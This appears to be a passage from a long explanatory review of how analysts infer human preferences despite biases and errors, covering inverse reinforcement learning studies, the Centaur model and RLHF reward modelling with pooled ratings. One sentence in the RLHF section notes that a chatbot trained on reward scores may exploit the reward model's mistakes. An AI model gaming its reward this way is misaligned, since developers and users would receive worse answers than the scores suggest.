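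Watching someone can be worse than not watching, because it can make an analyst confident of the wrong answer. After ten evenings, an analyst who assumed random errors with β = 1 put the odds that the dieter prefers cake at 403 to 1. If she really prefers fruit and keeps giving in to temptation, the analyst's log loss is log 404, or about 6.0. An analyst who had never watched her and thought she was equally likely to prefer either dessert would have a log loss of about 0.69.

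On the frozen lake, an agent that plans at most four steps ahead may consider only the reward at the bottom and go straight to it. An analyst who treats the agent as noisily rational assumes it considered both rewards, and so infers that the bottom one can't be much smaller than the top one.

Log loss can exaggerate the practical harm of such mistakes, because it does not measure how far the reward function the analyst thinks most likely is from the true one. In the layout where the rational agent made a detour, an analyst might be certain that the smaller reward was 0 when it was 1. The log loss would be infinite, but a robot that acted on this belief would still take the best route.

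In many of the simulations, an analyst who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed random errors. Even an analyst who confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, heavy discounting and a short horizon, did better than one who assumed random errors. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's proof that a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inference badly wrong, but their proof allows any reward function, while the analyst in the simulations had to choose among 64. Chan and colleagues add that an analyst still needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one.

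If the errors are random, a wrong value of β only rescales the rewards. But *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a person is mistaken about a task's objective, the inferred rewards contain an error that no number of demonstrations will remove.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

Because a wrong assumption about a person's bias can be so damaging, researchers have tried to learn the bias from data instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

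Shah and colleagues represent the planner as a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. Its layers imitate ten rounds of value iteration. Given a maze and the reward in each square, it produces a policy. The planner is differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a slight change to any of its numbers, or to any reward, would change the predicted behaviour. The computer can therefore learn either the planner or the rewards, when given the other, by making many small changes that bring the predicted behaviour closer to the observed behaviour.

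Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an algorithm can't learn both an agent's goals and its way of planning without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assume that an agent plans in the same way in all similar mazes. That assumption isn't enough, because an agent that always seeks the lowest reward also plans in the same way everywhere.

The researchers tried two ways of adding information. In the first, the analyst knows the agent's rewards in some of the mazes. The computer learns the planner from those mazes, then keeps the planner fixed while inferring the rewards in the other mazes. In the second, the analyst assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The computer first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased agent's behaviour.

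The researchers tested both methods in 14-by-14 mazes, each with a reward or a penalty on seven squares. One agent was optimal. Two discounted future rewards hyperbolically. One of these gave in to small rewards on its way to a large one, while the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. The remaining three were short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would take them, or underconfident about it. Each of the six agents also had a noisy version. The data included 8,000 policies from each agent and, when some rewards were known, the rewards for 7,000 of those policies.

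To score the inferred rewards, the researchers calculated how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following them. The table shows this as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the agents.

| How the analyst models the agent | Without noise | With noise | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
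| Learns the planner, starting from optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learns the planner from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Assumes optimal choice, with exact planning | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The first five rows all use the neural network. On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming optimal choice or noisy rationality, as long as the analyst added one of the two kinds of information. Without either kind, the inferred rewards were almost worthless.

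Scores varied widely around these averages, depending on the bias. Assuming noisy rationality worked well for the agent whose only fault was random error, scoring 91. For the two noisy agents that discounted hyperbolically, it scored only 77 and 75, while learning the planner from known rewards scored 99 for both. For the noisy overconfident agent, however, assuming noisy rationality scored 84, while learning the planner from known rewards scored only 79.

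The method in the last row uses exact calculations instead of the neural network and assumes that the agent is optimal. It scored 98 for the optimal agent, compared with 86 to 89 for the learned planners. It also beat them for every biased agent without noise, even though it ignored the biases. In these mazes, the network's approximate planning lowered scores more than wrongly assuming that a systematically biased agent was optimal. The researchers did not test exact planning that assumes noisy rationality, although Shah told the interviewer Daniel Filan that it would do better than the network version.

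The mazes may also make systematic biases look less important than they are. Shah told Filan that the score depends mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. An agent that takes a foolish route to that square still shows the analyst where the square is.

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted an agent's moves after the walls had changed position. Learning the planner from scratch predicted best, getting 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves right, compared with 62 to 64 per cent for the methods with added information and only 26 per cent for exact planning. Accuracy is low because several moves are often equally good. But the rewards inferred for the optimal agent were worth 3 per cent of the maximum when the planner was learned from scratch, and 98 per cent with exact planning. An analyst who chose the method that predicted best would therefore have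 picked the one with nearly worthless rewards. Steinhardt and Evans had warned of this danger, and Shah and colleagues could confirm it because they knew the true rewards.

Filan objected to one of Shah's examples, in which someone eats cake because of a bias towards the present. He said that eating cake is weak evidence that a person doesn't care about living long if the same person puts on a seatbelt. Shah replied that a system that assumes people choose optimally would conclude that they mind dying in accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. An analyst can always add details like this to the reward function to make a bias look like a preference.

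### A driver who ignores ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tested whether a few such additions could explain a driver with limited attention. Their simulated driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that leaves some objects out. Before setting off, it chooses a picture with probability proportional to

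exp(value of acting on the picture − number of objects in it + attention bias)

The value is the reward the driver would actually receive by planning with that picture, including the effect of any accidents. The attention bias adds a fixed weight for each object of a given kind.

In the simplest world, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. On ice, the car slips left or right 40 per cent of the time. Suppose the driver's weight for ice is −10. Adding an ice patch to the driver's mental picture then carries a penalty of 11 points, 1 for the extra object and 10 for the bias, so the driver will probably leave it out unless noticing it saves more than that. Ignoring ice between two cones loses only about 4 points on average (40 per cent of 10), so the driver will usually drive straight over it. Ice between parked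 cars is dangerous enough for the driver to notice.

The researchers generated 100 trips by such a driver and fitted a standard IRL model to them. They gave the model the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, another for driving on ice between cones, or both. It could also adjust β, the discount factor and a rate of purely random moves. The best-fitting model was noisier than the real driver and sometimes didn't reach the goal. The driver had visited two ice patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted model visited the first and largely avoided the second. Even the most flexible version fitted the trips much worse than the attention model that had generated them.

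Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scenario in which IRL would fail, so this result doesn't show how often it fails. They also allowed only a few extra rewards. Rawat and Rust showed that an analyst who can set a separate reward for every action in every state can reproduce any choice probabilities. But such rewards would not predict what the driver does on a road with ice in different places, whereas an attention bias would still apply there.

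The researchers then asked whether an analyst who knows the rewards can recover the attention biases. They simulated 1,000 drivers on 25 roads, with random weights for ice, cones and parked cars. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true weights, but those for parked cars were much less accurate. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers notice the cars even if they have a habit of ignoring them, so the habit has little effect on their behaviour and is hard to infer from it.

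The method also worked in a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes from data collected by Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. Eighty short trips, about 12 minutes of driving in total, were enough to estimate a driver's attention habits. The other cars followed the recorded movements of real traffic, but the driver whose biases the researchers inferred was still a program.

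### Inferring preferences and biases together

Banerjee and colleagues assume known rewards and leave joint inference of rewards and biases to future work. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once, using language models as the agents. They assigned goals to three models, using 23 combinations of the model's own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment. The models then played three games with a partner that followed fixed rules.

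The fitted error model adds four other departures from optimal play to noisy rationality. A player may discount later rounds, consider only the current round, tend to repeat or avoid its last move, or sometimes choose completely at random. Abels and colleagues make the weights add up to 1 to keep β separate from the overall size of the preferences. They also start from the belief that players are close to optimal, much as Shah and colleagues did in their second method.

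Letting the error model vary gave better predictions of choices in new situations than assuming optimal play. The inferred preferences also largely matched the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. But a few inferred preferences differed greatly between games. When the instruction was to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on the environment was 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss and 0.42 in a game about managing a shared resource.

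An instruction is a weaker check than a reward function programmed into an agent, because a language model may not follow it. The 0.42 could therefore mean that the models gave less weight to the environment than instructed, or that the method inferred that weight incorrectly. In the resource game, taking less can both protect the resource and raise a player's own earnings, so the same move can fit either motive.

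Inferring preferences is also difficult because people change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning people's biases assume that a person's policy stays the same. Suppose the dieter wants fruit and is gradually learning to resist cake. She eats cake on eight of her first ten evenings and on two of the next ten. An analyst who pools all twenty evenings and treats her mistakes as random will conclude that she likes the two desserts equally.

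## Experiments with people: ignorance, inconsistency and limited planning

Researchers cannot program a reward function into a real person, so they need some other standard to test their inferences against. Some give participants an objective, such as landing a spacecraft on a marked pad, and see which error model best predicts what they do. This tests the models against real mistakes. Others show participants somebody else's behaviour, ask what that person wants, and compare the answers with a program's. This tests only whether the program interprets behaviour the way people do.

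### Alice, Beth and the doughnuts

Evans and colleagues asked people to make judgements about somebody else. Their maps show a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, and a line marks the route someone took to lunch. On one map, Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but eats at a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd whichever food she prefers, because the other doughnut shop was closer to where she started. On another map, Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop Alice stopped at.

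Hyperbolic discounting can explain both routes. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be pleasant at first and regretted afterwards.

Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, and lunch at the café is worth 2 and then 8. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 and the doughnuts 2. With discounting, the plans have these values at the starting point:

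| Plan | Steps to lunch | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 3 | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 |
| Second doughnut shop | 4 | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 |
| Café by the short route | 6 | 2/7 + 8/8 = 1.29 |
| Café by the long route | 8 | 2/9 + 8/10 = 1.02 |

Alice sets off for the café by the short route, which has the highest value. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.67, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

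Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she expects to weigh her options later as she does now. Beth has the same tastes and discounts the future just as steeply, but she is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own choices correctly. She knows that the short route would end in doughnuts, which makes its real value to her 0.67, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

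In the equations, Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict a future choice. Alice predicts a choice d steps ahead by discounting everything relative to the present. Beth sets the delay to 0, because the choice will be immediate when she makes it.

The model also allows for random errors, using the noisily rational formula, and for false beliefs, such as thinking the noodle shop is probably open when it is closed. To infer what a person wants, a program takes many combinations of rewards, beliefs, noise and discounting, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each, given the person's route.

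From Alice's route, the program infers that she is either naive or very noisy. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, because she set off for it, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not have known, another possible explanation for her route is that she was heading there and settled for the café.

Modelling temptation makes the most difference when the program is given three of one person's lunches, two at a doughnut shop and one at the café, reached by Beth's long route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the long route as a random error. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. This probability rises if the analyst initially believes that very noisy behaviour is unlikely.

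The analyst could not tell from the dieter's ten evenings whether the dieter was giving in to temptation or just liked cake. A detour gives the analyst more information, because a person who simply liked doughnuts would have no reason to walk further to avoid them.

### What human observers inferred

In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations for Alice's or Beth's route on a scale from 1 to 3. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. The task was fairly easy, because participants had already seen two trips suggesting that the person preferred the café, and they knew that her beliefs were accurate.

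The second experiment gave 71 people no such background and asked them to explain a route in their own words. Most explanations matched something in the model. People mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking one doughnut shop more than the other, more often than temptation. The program also favoured these explanations. Temptation fits Alice's route only if the café is attractive enough for her to set off towards it but not enough for her to keep walking there. Few combinations of rewards meet both conditions.

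In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent said that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59, but the first number is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59 per cent confident and had named the likelier favourite, all of them would have said the café.

The sample is also small, at 50 people. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual formula gives about 14, so people in general may be evenly split. Still, participants clearly did not just count lunches, or nearly all would have said doughnuts.

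None of this shows that the inferences are true. Evans and colleagues drew the routes themselves, so there was no real Alice whose tastes they could check. Even with a real Alice, the program and the observers could make the same mistake, such as assuming that anyone who hesitates over doughnuts would rather eat vegetables. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority.

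### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

People can fail to get what they want without being tempted or misinformed. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models three other kinds of mistake. A person may briefly pursue the wrong goal, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". A person may plan only a few steps ahead, carry out those steps and then plan again, like someone who leaves home without their keys. Or a person may do something unintended, like dropping a block.

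This model still uses the noisily rational formula, but applies it to planning instead of acting. The simulated agent examines possible situations one at a time and is more likely to examine those that seem to lead efficiently to the goal. It stops when it finds a complete plan or has used up a limited number of planning steps.

The researchers tested the model with animations of an agent in a maze. The agent wants one of three coloured gems. The gems may be behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, the red gem is behind two doors. The agent uses its key on the first door without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck at the second.

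Human observers identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the agent would fail. At that moment, the noisily rational model assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. This model assumes that the agent has worked out the consequences of every move, and such an agent would hardly ever waste a key it needed.

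Over 16 animations, the new model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. In a second experiment, 27 people watched an agent build words out of lettered blocks, and the correlation was 0.86. When the agent spelled "paer", people inferred that it wanted "pear", while the noisily rational model gave higher probability to words like "reap", which needed fewer moves to complete.

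The simpler models did slightly better in some cases. In the maze, models that allowed only for random slips matched people's judgements best when the agent's only mistakes were slips. In the block task, the noisily rational model did well even when the agent planned badly, probably because the agent could undo its planning mistakes in one or two moves, so they looked like slips.

The researchers chose each model's settings to match the participants' judgements as closely as possible. For the noisily rational model in the maze, the best β was 0.125, the lowest value they tried. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route. At this β, an agent would take such a step 78 per cent as often as the best step. The model could account for a wasted key only by treating the agent's moves as almost random.

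The agents in these animations had definite goals, and participants earned more money for guessing them correctly. This gives a better standard for judging participants' inferences than the doughnut experiments had. But the researchers designed the animations to contain the mistakes in their model, so the results show that people can infer goals despite such mistakes, but not how often people make them.

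Participants could infer goals without knowing how to explain what had gone wrong. When asked about the last animations, they noticed a mistake in 81 per cent of the maze animations that contained one and 70 per cent of the block animations, but they accurately identified slips only 20 per cent of the time.

### Users who misjudge the controls

Experimenters can give participants an objective and then study the mistakes they make. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) suggest that a person who steers badly may be choosing sensibly based on a wrong idea of what the controls do.

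Pushing a boat's tiller to the left turns the boat to the right. A beginner who doesn't know this and wants to reach a pier on the left will push left and sail right. An analyst who assumes the beginner understands tillers will infer that the beginner wants to go right, and will become more certain with every push.

To avoid this mistake, the analyst replaces the real effects of actions in the usual equation with the effects the person expects:

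Q(s, a) = Σ P_believed(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). In ordinary IRL, the analyst takes the probabilities P from the real world and solves for the rewards r. Reddy and colleagues instead start with tasks whose rewards are known and solve for P. They then keep P fixed and infer what the person wants in a new task. An analyst who had watched the beginner steer towards known piers could interpret a later push to the left correctly.

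One known task is rarely enough to infer what a person believes. If the beginner has only aimed for one pier, their behaviour also fits the belief that every push leads to that pier. Asking them to steer towards several piers rules out this explanation. Another solution is to assume that the person's beliefs resemble reality, but this helps only if the assumption is true.

In a simulated maze, standard IRL failed to recover the rewards of an agent with false beliefs, but succeeded once the researchers had learned those beliefs from other tasks. Learning the beliefs and rewards together worked better than acting at random but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't determine both a planner and its rewards.

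Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with nine landing sites as the known tasks. A program looked for a version of the game's physics in which the players' moves would have been closer to optimal. It found one that ran more slowly than the real game, which fits the players' tendency to act as though gravity were weaker than it was.

The researchers used this slower version to help the players. The program worked out where each player expected to go next, then fired the engines so that the spacecraft actually went there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

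This improvement suggests that the program had learned something useful about the players, but it doesn't show that they held the beliefs the program inferred. Reddy and colleagues point out that nobody knows what a real player believes about the physics. Their program also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could help even a player who understood gravity perfectly but had slow reactions. The researchers add that people who know the real physics may still plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to compute. If so, lessons in physics would not improve their play.

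### Errors that repeat

The noisily rational model treats each error as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the analyst takes it as given that a shorter walk is better, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats the first four choices as separate errors that don't make a fifth more likely.

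Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the noisily rational formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but they keep using whichever policy they have. Each action therefore helps the analyst work out which one it is.

Suppose B is worth 1 more than A or C, β is 1, and everyone takes their usual route 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. Before seeing any walks, the analyst thinks there is a 54 per cent chance that the person's usual route is B, and a 23 per cent chance each for A and C. After seeing the person take A four days in a row, the analyst is almost certain that A is the usual route, and puts the chance of A on the fifth day at 90 per cent. Under the noisily rational model, that chance is still 21 per cent.

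Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes in the current situation and a set of random numbers. Each set of random numbers produces a different policy covering every situation. The training favours both high rewards and variety among the policies. The researchers then simulate thousands of games with these policies and train a second network to predict a player's next move from the moves so far.

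The test used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together, in three kitchens. The noisily rational model and a model of optimal play both predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other human players, although it had not been trained on any human games beforehand. It could adapt to each player within a game of less than three minutes because people kept making the same poor move in the same situation.

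Part of this advantage comes from being able to adapt, since the noisily rational model in the comparison could not change its predictions during the game. Robot partners trained with the new model also cooperated better than those trained with the noisily rational model, but they were playing with a simulated human, so this result is weaker evidence than the predictions of how real people played.

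Laidlaw and Dragan knew the players' objective, which was to deliver soup, and left inferring unknown rewards to later work. They argue that if the noisily rational model can't explain behaviour when the rewards are known, an analyst can't use it to infer the correct rewards from behaviour. That claim is too general, because Skalse and Abate showed that the model can still find the best policy if people choose the best action more often than any other. People who habitually take the longer route don't meet that condition.

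The walker example also shows how modelling habits could help infer preferences. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether the walker prefers route A or B, but thinks the preferred route is worth 1 more than each of the other two. Under the noisily rational model, the odds that the walker prefers A are 55 to 1 after four days of A and about 22,000 to 1 after ten. If the model includes a usual route, these days mostly provide the same information, and the odds never rise above about 2.3 to 1 however long the analyst watches. The analyst avoids false confidence, but still can't tell whether the walker likes route A or has just got used to it.

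### Measuring β in real people

An analyst who uses the noisily rational model has to choose a value for β, and many simply set it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate it by giving people a known objective first. If r(c) is the reward of option c under that objective, the analyst finds the β that maximises

β × r(chosen option) − log Σ exp(β × r(c))

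added up over the person's choices. The sum inside the formula covers all the options available each time. The analyst then uses this β to infer what the person wants when the objective is unknown.

Overestimating β is usually worse than underestimating it. Over the dieter's ten evenings, each evening she ate cake multiplied the odds that she prefers cake by 2.7 when β was 1. If β were 5, a single evening of cake eaten by mistake would multiply them by 148. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under the true rewards, the probability the model gives to a mistaken choice falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. But if a person never makes mistakes, the true rewards remain among the best-fitting ones at any β, so an analyst who sets β too low only needs more choices to become confident.

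The right β also depends on what people have to do. Ghosal and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback to a robot: demonstrating a task, choosing the better of two routes, and deciding when to stop the robot. They treat each as a noisily rational choice from a different set of options. Somebody who struggles with a joystick may give poor demonstrations but answer simple comparisons almost perfectly. Using the same β for both would make the robot give too much weight to the demonstrations or too little to the comparisons.

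Even if people are equally noisy in every kind of feedback, the most informative kind depends on β. In simulations, the robot learned most from demonstrations when β was high, because a demonstration picks one route out of many. It learned more from comparisons when β was low. A very noisy person choosing from many routes will often pick one that reveals little about their preferences, while the robot can choose two routes whose comparison will be informative.

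Underestimating β can also cause problems when the robot decides what to ask. In one simulation, the simulated people were much better at comparisons than at demonstrations, with a β of 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both chose worse questions, which made its inferences worse.

Fitting β helped with some simulated biases but not with optimism. For an extremely short-sighted agent, the noisily rational model fitted the behaviour well, and the best β hardly changed from task to task. But the inferred rewards were still worse than those from a correct model of the bias, because many different rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well.

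Seven people then took part in a maze study. The researchers gave them five objectives in turn and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. To infer each objective, the researchers used a β estimated from the other four. With demonstrations, this worked better than setting β to 1, while with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, it worked about equally well. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

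Seven people are too few to show how much β varies across a population. Ghosal and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to get people to adopt an assigned objective outside the laboratory. A person who cares little about a practice task may make more mistakes in it than in choices that matter to them, so the estimated β would be too low.

Later work has extended this approach to more kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of what is good or bad. It describes each as a choice from a set of options. A rating, for example, is a choice of a number from a range.

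### Centaur and its critics

These studies each modelled a few kinds of mistake, mostly with a few dozen participants. Marcel Binz and colleagues instead built Centaur, a program that learns to predict human choices without anyone specifying how people make them. They described it in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, and a 2025 *Nature* paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

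The researchers made Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a large language model, on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all described in ordinary language. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also made good predictions when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure, or tested it on entirely new kinds of task.

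Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the data set but call Centaur a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They object mainly that Centaur offers no mechanism. An established theory of memory rules out, for example, memories that become easier to recall the longer they go unused. Centaur could probably learn to predict such memories if they appeared in its training data. It has 70 billion adjustable numbers, or about 7,000 for every choice it learned from.

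They also point out that Centaur reads a written version of each experiment, while many of the original participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly. Nobody had tested the written versions on people to see whether they would behave the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises further doubts about whether reproducing people's behaviour is a sign that a model thinks like them.

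Other researchers accept the lack of a mechanism in exchange for better predictions. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), which applies the idea to how programmers understand code, says that such models are harder to interpret but show promise of generalising much better. It adds that researchers can use Centaur to improve simpler models until those models predict almost as well.

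The debate about mechanisms is mostly about how people think, but one of Orr and colleagues' criticisms applies directly to preferences. They say that bounded rationality is meaningful only if a model specifies the limits on people's thinking, and that Centaur doesn't. Centaur also doesn't specify what people want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, it estimates the policy π and has no separate planner or reward function. Christiano argued that even perfect predictions of this kind would leave a person's goals undetermined.

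Suppose a program like Centaur learned that the dieter eats cake on 70 per cent of ordinary evenings and 95 per cent of evenings when she has skipped lunch. A café owner could use these numbers to decide how many cakes to bake. Someone trying to help the dieter would need to know whether hunger makes her want cake more or makes cake harder to resist, but the predictions are the same in both cases.

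If Centaur can predict choices that a simpler model treats as random errors, those choices are not random and the simpler model's account of error is wrong. Binz and colleagues used this idea to study how people choose between two products rated by four experts, who were reliable 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. Under a simple rule, people would pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Centaur correctly predicted some cases where people broke this rule by picking the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A model that took a weighted average of the two considerations then predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

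Predicting those choices does not show whether they were mistakes. Suppose only the 90 per cent expert favours product A, the 80 and 70 per cent experts favour product B, and the fourth likes both. If each percentage is the chance that an expert who favours one product is right, and the experts err independently, the first expert's opinion gives odds of 9 to 1 for A. The opinions of the two who favour B together give odds of 4 × 2.33, or about 9.3 to 1, for B. The products are almost equally good bets, so a person who picks A loses very little. This calculation relies on the experts' stated reliability and on the assumption that people wanted the better product, neither of which comes from the choices Centaur predicts.

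## Human ratings of language models: bias and disagreement treated as noise

Companies that train chatbots use people's choices to decide how a chatbot should behave, so predicting those choices isn't enough. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. Software then infers a reward from their picks, using the noisily rational formula as its error model, and trains the chatbot to maximize that reward.

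### From ratings to a trained chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. In the first, developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers that people wrote.

Next, the developers collect comparisons. In PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbots, one user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score r. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisily rational formula for two options, with scores as the utilities and β set to 1. The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability that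 the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the other, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

In the last stage, the developers train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot trained only to get high scores may exploit them, so the developers add a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The chatbot maximises

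average score − τ × divergence from the original chatbot

where the divergence is again Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets the size of the penalty. The dieter who found it an effort to depart from her starting tendencies faced the same problem, and the solution has the same form: multiply each answer's original probability by exp(score/τ), then rescale. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

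The noise assumption is part of the loss function. Each answer gets one score for all raters, so the function treats disagreement between two raters about the same pair as chance. It also assumes that raters' errors don't favour any particular kind of answer.

The final stage can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference in score is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With τ at 0.2, a chatbot that gave the two answers equally often before this stage will give A 88 per cent of the time after it.

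### When raters want different things

Suppose the 60 per cent prefer A by 1 unit of utility, the other 40 per cent prefer B by 10, and nobody makes mistakes. The pooled ratings still put A ahead by 0.41. But among 100 raters, choosing A over B gives the first group 60 more units in total and the second group 400 fewer. Total utility is therefore higher with B, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will never reveal this.

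*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's income, mood or idea of what makes an answer good.

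Random errors would help in the 60/40 example because, as in the simulations, mistakes carry information about how much people care. If raters are noisily rational with β = 1, those who slightly prefer A choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost never choose A by mistake. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, so B leads. A leads only if β is above about 1.6.

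*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys worst-case results that fit this pattern. The results apply when raters are noisily rational and each makes one comparison. The parameter β is higher when raters are more careful. When β is large, for any method of choosing answers, there is some population in which the best available average utility is about β/2 times what the method achieves. For standard RLHF without the divergence penalty, the worst ratio is at least about β. The worst case therefore gets worse as raters become more careful.

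One objection is that utilities may not be comparable across people, in which case the sum that favours B is meaningless. Raters' choices can't settle this, because dividing the second group's utilities by 20 would change none of their error-free choices but would make the total favour A by 60 to 20. Halpern and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much any one person can count. This assumption is a decision about fairness that ratings can't confirm. Pooling the ratings also involves such a decision, because giving every comparison the same weight is a way of weighing people against each other.

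With more than two answers, Bradley–Terry training ranks them in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer from the set. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match when data is unlimited and the reward model can give any answer any score.

The proof works because the loss is smallest when each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted share, so the answers that win more must have higher scores.

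Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank A above B above C, and 40 per cent rank B above C above A. If developers compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. Adding C, which nobody ranks first and which might be only a clumsier version of B, has turned A's lead of 0.41 into a deficit of 0.31. This is the bus problem again, and language models can produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, much as Bobu and colleagues did for robot routes.

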